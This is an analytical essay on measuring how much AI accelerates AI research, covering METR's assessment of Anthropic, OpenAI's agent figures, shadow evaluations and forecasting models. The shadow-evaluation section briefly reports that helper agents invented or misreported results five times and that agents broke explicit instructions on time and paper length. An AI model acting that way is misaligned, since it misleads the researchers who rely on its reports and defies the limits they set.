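This rule gives a quick check on reported speedups. For a fourfold gain, AI has to speed up at least 75% of the necessary work, even if that part now takes no time. If AI makes that part ten times as fast, the share has to be 83%. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's staff claimed a 12-fold gain on average in October 2026, which requires a share of at least 92%. METR considered those informal polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

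The limit holds only while people work the same way. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code, and it now also has Claude check proposed changes for bugs. By its own analysis, having Claude check every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. If AI takes over more of the reviewing, it speeds up a larger share of the work, and the limit rises.

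Small changes in the share of work that AI speeds up matter more as that share approaches 100%. Raising it from 50% to 55% raises the limit on researchers' overall speedup from 2 times to about 2.2 times, but raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the limit from 10 times to 20 times. At that stage, researchers' potential speedup depends mostly on the few tasks AI still can't speed up.

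## Finding the research tasks that still need people

To find the tasks that AI can't yet speed up, we first need a list of what researchers do. In 2024, eight researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described their work as a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results. They came up with hypotheses quickly and took much longer to implement them, but both steps were crucial. AI has since taken over a large part of the implementation.

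Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides research at a frontier company into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and more than sixty tasks. Forecasters can use such a list to check which parts of the job a benchmark covers. The table uses a similar division.

| Part of research | What AI can do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Suggest directions | Setting priorities |
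| Designing experiments | Propose sensible hypotheses and tests | Choosing good data and making tests large enough |
| Writing code | Write over 80% of the code Anthropic merges | Setting the goal and some of the review |
| Running and debugging | Run hundreds of experiments and fix most faults | Occasional faults in the agent's own software |
| Interpreting results | Find errors in its own statistics | Judging how far a result applies |
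| Deciding what to pursue | Sometimes pick a better next step than a researcher | Giving up on an approach that is failing |

### Tasks with a score

AI does best on tasks where success can be measured by a number. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a system called autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly changes the code that trains a small model and measures the result. Karpathy had already spent months tuning his training code by hand, but in one night the agent found adjustments he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. Karpathy reports that over a run of about two days, the agent did roughly 700 experiments and made training 11% faster.

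Anthropic gives each new model a similar task, which is to make training code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so this result doesn't mean Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. The comparisons between models and with a person are more informative.

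Anthropic has also let agents design their own experiments on how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, closing 97% of the gap would mean reaching 79.4%. The agents closed 97%, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week.

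The agents worked for 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people work in a 40-hour week, and used roughly $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so a high score in a small experiment made the discovery look more useful than it was.

### Questions without a score

Many research questions have no score to improve. Some developers have tested AI on such questions by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, and a few have passed review. In 2025, one of three manuscripts by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers also often disagree. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted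 papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried another method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the main questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differ from earlier data, for use with AI models that analyse tables.

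For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credits to run the model, further credits for experiments, and web access. The original authors then graded its paper as conference reviewers would. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical fault except a bug in the software that ran them. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

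The agents went wrong when those hypotheses failed small tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It never tried a fundamentally different one, and argued instead that no method of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

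The agents had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the experiments. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance through about 15 rounds of revision. Neither agent spent even half of its API budget, and both broke explicit instructions about exploration time and paper length.

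Dishonesty was not the cause, since the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught the error each time.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. The model found a better data set, one that had really changed over time or between settings. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It made no new contribution either.

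### How much two papers can show

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The team could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic limits the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

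The experiment also has no human comparison. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing power, and nobody knows what they would have produced in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left money and time unused, and that the graders objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. That is a good answer for the first two runs but a weaker one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran out of money, although the overspending was poor planning.

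More reasoning did improve the papers. In trial runs without the extra reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues didn't send them to the experts. The failures are therefore good evidence about mid-2026 agents but only weak evidence of a permanent limit.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

AI companies can observe far more research than outsiders can. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where it "leads", it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

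Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, so close to two thirds was at level 3, and none was at level 5. The share that Claude led was less than 1% in February according to Mint, and 1% in March according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, so the increase took about half a year.

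The 26% figure is the wrong value for a in the formula for the maximum speed-up, 1/(1 − a), because people still spend time supervising work that Claude leads, and they also save time on level 3 work.

The share can also rise without AI taking over any existing work. Suppose a company does 100 units of research and AI leads one of them. If AI makes it easy to do 34 extra units and leads them all, it now leads 35 of 134 units, or 26%, while people still lead the other 99. This could explain part of the rise at Anthropic, whose staff also use Claude for work they would otherwise have skipped.

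OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since records began in January 2025, though they also had more compute.

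Over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of such tasks unaided, whatever their success rate. For example, if 80% of tasks succeeded and people helped with 55% of those, agents would have completed 36% alone. An intervention may be only a brief correction, and a human intern would need some too. But with interventions this common, "intern" doesn't mean a system that people can leave alone for days.

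Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning, and people also still set priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. That may reflect what researchers choose to delegate as well as what the agents can do.

Anthropic reports that in May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks without needing correction, up 50 percentage points in six months. Its example is finding out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The cause was hard to find, but it was easy to tell when the crashes had stopped. A research question can be open-ended in a more demanding sense, because it is hard to tell whether the answer is correct or worth having.

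Each organisation measured itself. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other work records, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the same scale "quite subjective". A Claude model judged whether Claude's coding sessions had succeeded, and OpenAI also used an AI classifier. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', and these evaluators could check whether the ratings are fair.

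### Whether judgement will stay scarce

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It judged the model's answer better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

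That sample favours the models, because it contains only moments when the researcher chose badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. By a rough calculation from the two figures, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher more than half the time only if at least 68% of the researcher's choices were bad. The models' judgement about the next step seems to be improving, but these results don't show that it is better than people's.

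Anthropic suggests that research taste may be just another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires. It also argues that AI could greatly speed up research without good taste. Its reasons are that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If direction-setting is 9% of the work and only that part stays slow, researchers could become up to 11 times as fast. But Kirgis and colleagues found that AI also showed poor judgement when choosing data, interpreting results and responding to criticism. If people have to supervise all of those tasks, much more than 9% of the work stays slow.

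The claim that progress is mostly incremental is also disputable. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains they could explain to two large changes, chiefly the Transformer. An agent that is excellent at small improvements might have found neither. However, the Transformer became more valuable as companies trained larger models, and training them took a great deal of the ordinary engineering that AI now does well.

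*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much of AI research is essentially software engineering, which would mean that current systems can already do a lot of it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect fast progress on things that are easy to measure, such as making models cheaper to run, but not explosive progress in every area. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* predicts that research agents will bring diminishing returns until AI can do the whole research loop. If so, disappointing results from today's agents would be weak evidence about what happens once AI can do the whole loop.

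AI could make up for weak judgement by trying more ideas. Karpathy thinks researchers trust their intuition too much and should not intervene where an objective measure exists, although he expects AI to be worse at "softer" work. How well this works depends on how much each test costs.

Suppose one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works, compared with one in fifty of an AI's. Suppose also that a small test passes every good idea and 5% of the bad ones. To find 10 good ideas, the researcher has to test 100, and 4 or 5 bad ones also pass. The AI has to test 500, and about 25 bad ones pass. The AI therefore needs five times as many small tests, and then more than twice as many larger tests to separate the good ideas from the bad. This is practical on a model small enough to train in minutes. But if even the first test takes 1% of the compute of the largest training run, the laboratory will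 run out of compute long before it has tested all the AI's ideas.

Better AI reviewers could reject weak ideas before anyone tests them, and developers could also use their verdicts to train agents. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations correctly identified many faults. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers could recognise good research or would reject almost anything. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving the same reviewers a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers.

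## Reading the acceleration measured at Anthropic

Tests of single research tasks can't show whether whole models are improving faster. To find out, METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

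Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models and records of training efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

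Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Even the researchers who saw everything were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

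According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Those expectations make a wishful reading of the data less likely, but readers would still need to see the data to check the result.

### The one measurement outsiders can examine

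The main published evidence of the acceleration is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The newest model in the data, an unreleased model METR calls Model 4, scored 178.6, according to *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The public model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 174.5.

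A forum contributor, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. How much the pace has changed depends on which models the chart includes and what shape of line one fits:

| Reading of the scores | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
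| One change of pace in October 2025, with unreleased models (METR) | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's estimate for its Haiku 5.5 model, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| A jump at Mythos Preview and a faster pace afterwards (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| The same jump, with the faster pace starting ten weeks later (dprkay) | 1.69 |

The measured acceleration could be a one-time jump from training a larger model. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year, then trains a much larger model that adds 10 points at once. It gains 25 points that year, 1.67 times its usual gain, but the next year it gains 15 again. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, raised this possibility because leaked information described the model as part of a new, larger tier.

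METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay wondered whether this rules out a single jump in compute or only a faster growth rate. Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7 that dprkay found it hard not to assume a jump. But dprkay's fits that include a jump still show a pace more than 60% faster than before.

### Three reasons the scores could mislead

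AECI measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. Companies can train directly for such tasks, and Anthropic may tune its models more closely to the benchmarks it uses internally than to those Epoch AI runs independently. A constant amount of tuning would raise every score without changing the trend. Tuning could create a false acceleration only if Anthropic had increased it from late 2025. METR accepts that the focus on checkable tasks could exaggerate the speed-up, but also saw signs that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

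Another possibility is that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which METR also lists among its reasons for caution. If a normal pace were 20 points a year instead of 15, the recent pace would be only 1.45 times normal.

The best score on Epoch AI's own index, which covers models from all companies, rose by about 14 to 16 points a year between 2024 and September 2026. If a point means roughly the same on both indexes, Anthropic's earlier pace was ordinary for the industry. But the public trend shows no doubling since October 2025, so anyone who accepts METR's figure has to explain why Anthropic diverged from that trend.

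Unreleased models explain part of the difference. A company that gains 29 points a year instead of 15 ends the year 14 points higher. Model 4 was 4.1 points ahead of Opus 5.5, so leaving it out of a public index would hide less than a third of that extra gain. Anthropic may also have started behind the best models and caught up, which is easier than leading. Or the scores on the two indexes, which don't use identical tests, may have diverged. The public trend is therefore a good reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace, but a weaker reason to doubt that Anthropic has.

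### Whether AI is the cause

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be moving 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore be multiplying the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. According to the outline that podcast host Luisa Rodriguez gives in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. A single discovery raises scores once, while keeping up a doubled pace takes a steady supply of extra discoveries.

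Some of Anthropic's researchers gave other explanations. Of the 11 quoted in METR's report, dprkay counted two who mentioned hiring, one of whom considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

The timing is also hard to explain. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the faster trend began. If the pace then stayed at twice the old rate all year, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the other causes' contribution shrank. dprkay suggests instead that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. There are too few models, and their scores are too uncertain, to tell whether the pace doubled at once or gradually.

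### From faster models to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecasts helped to start this dispute. She now works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra worked backwards from the doubled pace to estimate how much research labour AI must be adding.

She begins with the fact that better algorithms are only one source of progress. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra speed:

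algorithms' speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / (algorithms' share of progress)

Doubling the pace of progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast if they normally account for two thirds of progress, and 3 times as fast if they account for half. Cotra gives the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

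Next she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that σ is 1, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to add more and more labour to keep the pace at its new level. Her rough guess is that the uplift today must be about tenfold, in the sense of making researchers ten times as fast rather than having ten times as many.

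The last step depends heavily on how long AI has been driving the speed-up. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, r is 1.5 and λ is 1. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast then takes 6.25 times the labour at first, about 11 times after three months, 19 times after six months and 56 times after a year. Cotra's tenfold figure therefore fits better with an AI-driven speed-up that is only a few months old than with one that began in October 2025.

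### The weights are assumptions

Other weights and values of σ fit the doubled pace equally well. The table gives the labour needed if experiment compute stays unchanged, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Assumption | Labour needed if algorithms improve 2 times as fast | Labour needed if they improve 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, σ = 1 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
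| Equal weights, σ = 0.83 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Equal weights, σ = 0.71 | 5.2 | 22 |
| Labour's weight one third, σ = 1 | 8 | 27 |
| Labour's weight one third, σ = 0.71 | 26 | Impossible |

Cotra assumes equal weights to calculate the labour, so her result can't show that the weights are equal. A sceptic who believes compute matters twice as much as labour would conclude that AI is adding even more labour than she thinks. The measurement does count against the lowest ceilings. For example, if AI has made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast without extra experiments, the ceiling can't be only twice the old pace.

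The condition "without extra experiments" matters a lot, and METR's published finding about compute concerns training, not experiments. With equal weights and a σ of 1, the labour needed for a 2.5-fold speed-up would fall from 6.25 times to about 3 times if Anthropic's experiment compute were also double what its old trend would have given.

Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model claimed an average 12-fold gain in informal polls and interviews, which are the only check on Cotra's tenfold figure from inside the company. This gain was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual gains don't add up to a gain for the whole company. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed with AI by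 a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce 12 to 8, which fits four of the five rows in the table.

### What OpenAI's figures suggest

OpenAI has since published a second set of measurements. It included a more careful question, asking researchers what share of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30%. When a separate question asked about headcount instead, the median was 40%.

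If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as a full team without agents, the agents are worth about 1.7 times as many people. The two answers together also imply weights. With w as labour's weight and a σ of 1, both trades should represent the same gain in research:

(1/0.6)^w = (1/0.7)^(1 − w)

This gives a w of about 0.41, so compute matters somewhat more than labour, and agents speed up research by only about 23%, far short of doubling its pace.

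The calculation is rough. The researchers answered the questions separately, teams can differ widely from the median, and people may be reluctant to give up their colleagues. Three months is also too short for a team to reorganise around the loss. OpenAI's agents may also help less than Anthropic's. Still, a question about what people would give up is harder to answer carelessly than a Slack poll, and the answers make a tenfold uplift at a similar company harder to believe.

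In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam doubts that benchmark trends describe real research at all. He compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

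OpenAI's own figures support his view of how capable agents are, but less clearly his view of how their ability has grown. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The results also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

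Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has published so little. His argument doesn't contradict METR's main finding, which covers only well-specified tasks. It is a better objection to Cotra's inference, because agents that fail at more than half of these tasks would have to be enormously useful on the rest to make every researcher ten times as fast. The agents could be more useful than their success rates suggest if researchers can fix most of the failures with brief help.

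### No clear bottleneck for a year

METR saw no evidence of major limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis.

This result is compatible with the view that compute will limit progress. Models based on that view predict almost the same pace as competing models when labour has grown only a few-fold, and the compute limit matters later. METR was also told that Anthropic's research is faster mainly because AI assists people, although there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. A laboratory where AI did all the work could meet limits that one with human researchers has not yet reached.

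### What Anthropic has said about the twofold line

The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra's summary, overall progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI has to be a plausible cause.

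In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. It had become less confident in this judgement because its models were reaching top scores on its most concrete tests (Benzinga, 2026). The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

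METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

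By early November, Anthropic had stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The uncertainty about the baseline matters because the policy compares progress with the *fastest* sustained rate of the past. If March 2024 to October 2025 was a slow period, a doubling since then might not be enough to meet the threshold.

On 20 November METR followed its assessment with tests of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would share its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its policy. That analysis would help outsiders choose between the rival readings only if it gave the growth of experiment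 compute and explained how much of the speed-up Anthropic attributes to AI. These are the details the company has so far been least willing to publish.

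## Turning the estimates into a forecast

Suppose that a certain level of AI capability is six years away at the old pace of progress. Half of that progress comes from better algorithms and half from training compute, which keeps growing as before. If algorithms start to improve m times as fast, the wait becomes:

wait in years = 6 / (0.5 × m + 0.5)

If m is 3, overall progress is twice as fast and the wait falls to three years. If m is 5.7, progress is 3.3 times as fast and the wait is 1.8 years. An m of 5.7 is the most that unlimited labour can achieve with fixed experiment compute, equal weights and a σ of 0.71. Slower growth in training compute would lengthen the wait. If compute contributed half as much progress each year as before, the wait would be 3.4 years with an m of 3.

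The formula assumes that m stays constant, but m is hard to keep constant because ideas get harder to find. Suppose that efficiency used to triple each year, r is 1.5 and λ is 1. Research effort had to roughly double each year to sustain that pace. To keep algorithms improving three times as fast, effort has to grow ninefold each year. If AI instead triples research effort once and effort then grows at its old rate, the extra speed fades and the wait is 5.3 years. Self-reinforcing growth shortens the wait, because each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last.

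| After the initial speed-up | Wait if m starts at 3 | Wait if m starts at 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort returns to its old growth rate | 5.3 years | 4.8 years |
| Algorithms keep improving at the new pace | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Each doubling of efficiency takes 10% less time than the last | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Each doubling takes 21% less time than the last | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The last row assumes an r of 1.5 and that experiments need less compute in proportion to gains in algorithmic efficiency. It is an extreme case, since even with m starting at 3, algorithms would have to become nearly 200,000 times as efficient in under a year. But the table shows that the same initial speed-up can mean a wait of less than one year or more than five, so a forecaster can't infer much about the date from today's speed-up alone.

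### What could happen once AI does all the research

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden built Forethought's simulation of what would happen after AI replaced every researcher at a company. They assume that AI supplies 900 times as much labour as the researchers did, that the stock of chips stays fixed, and that half of recent progress came from software, which here includes data and every other source of progress except compute. In the simulation, labour and experiment compute combine with a σ of 1, and better software increases the supply of AI labour.

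They ran the simulation many times with different values for the quantities they were least sure of:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 |
| Returns to research with experiment compute fixed (αr) | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limit | A factor of 10^6 to 10^16 |

In about 60% of runs, at least three years of overall AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. Because the simulation holds compute fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT.

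The median initial speed-up of 8 is fairly cautious, because with a σ of 1 and a labour weight of one third, 900 times the labour would make algorithms improve 9.7 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden cite AI 2027's interviews with researchers, who guessed that having only a tenth of their compute would slow their progress by 40%. AI 2027 used this answer and some further assumptions to estimate a 21-fold speed-up. At a σ of 1, the answer implies that compute's weight is only 0.22, far below the two thirds that company spending suggests. Either the researchers underestimated how much they need their compute, or spending is a poor guide to the weights.

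The median αr of 1.2 is more optimistic than Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which were all below 1 after they allowed for fixed experiment compute. At those lower values, the speed-up would fade from the start, though it could still be large.

The simulation gives no calendar date, because it starts when AI can already do all the research. It also leaves out growth in compute, which would add to the progress, and pauses for safety, which would delay it. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers. It concludes more broadly that progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast over a year and possibly more than 10 times, but not 30 times unless AI finds a very different way of making progress.

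### When AI might take over the coding

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote AI 2027, has a model that gives dates for AI milestones. The first milestone is the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They estimate how much effective compute such an AI would need, then project when a company will reach that amount.

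The forecast originally used METR's time horizon to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and possibly none does. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster and faster as effective compute increases, and the answer can change the date enormously.

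In August 2026 the group added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer the second. They subtract 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and then extrapolate the remainder using its doubling time. If AI now makes engineers 1.6 times as fast and the remainder of 0.6 doubles every six months, the remainder will reach 2.4 after a year, for an uplift of 3.4.

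This method doesn't require guessing the right time horizon, but it does require a good estimate of today's uplift. Redwood Research guessed that the uplift for Anthropic's staff in spring 2026 was about 1.55, whereas the staff themselves said 4. Subtracting 1 leaves remainders of 0.55 and 3, which are about two and a half doublings apart. If the remainder doubles every six months, that disagreement alone shifts the forecast date by about 15 months.

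People may still have to decide what to test after AI has taken over the coding, so the model has a later milestone for AI that can replace researchers too. Human labour and compute also remain inputs. The AI Futures Project expects both to grow more slowly in later years, which is one reason its forecasts have a long tail of late dates. If AI has not automated coding by the time growth in compute slows, automating it could take many more years.

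Thomas Kwa built a simpler version with eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes* (2026), this version predicted in February 2026 that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham, Althoff and their co-authors found that AI's contribution to research probably cannot yet sustain an acceleration. For that, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by about 15%, but they estimated from staff surveys that the actual gain is no more than 9%.

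Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a method that needs no surveys. They estimate that one extra point makes AI labour 15–30% more effective for the same amount of inference compute. The gain in total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. To reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be about half if the gain per point is 30%, and all of research spending if it is 15%.

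No company has published this share. OpenAI said that internal coding inference took up 100 times as large a share of its research compute as it had six months earlier. That share must therefore have started at 1% or less, but we don't know where it ended. The range of 15–30% comes from older models and combines two separate studies, so this is only a rough check. It points in the same direction as the surveys and shows which number a company would need to publish.

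Their model also separates the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that make it useful elsewhere. AI could keep getting better at making training code efficient while improving slowly at running a business. The forecast date for AI that automates its own research could therefore be earlier than the date for AI that can do every office job, though a research breakthrough could close the gap quickly.

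### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI

The most recent of these models, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead divides AI's contribution into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of inference compute on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. Tadepalli shows that a software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

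If efficiency improves and capability doesn't, AI labour becomes abundant, but the tasks that still need humans slow the research. If only capability improves, the laboratory needs fewer people, but its supply of AI labour doesn't grow, so the same chips have to cover more tasks.

The usual condition applies to efficiency: returns to research must exceed 1. However, Tadepalli mainly measures how fast trained models become cheaper to run. Each year, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold and the number of researchers about 2.4-fold, so the returns are 1.07.

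Capability is harder to measure because there is no public record of which research tasks AI has automated. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. In METR's test tasks, tasks become rarer in a regular pattern as they get longer, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the part of the trend due to growing compute, Tadepalli gets capability returns of 3.45, which also have to exceed 1.

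Both central estimates pass, but both are uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, with these results:

| Condition | Share of draws in which it holds |
|---|---|
| Efficiency returns above 1 | 56% |
| Capability returns above 1 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | 49% |

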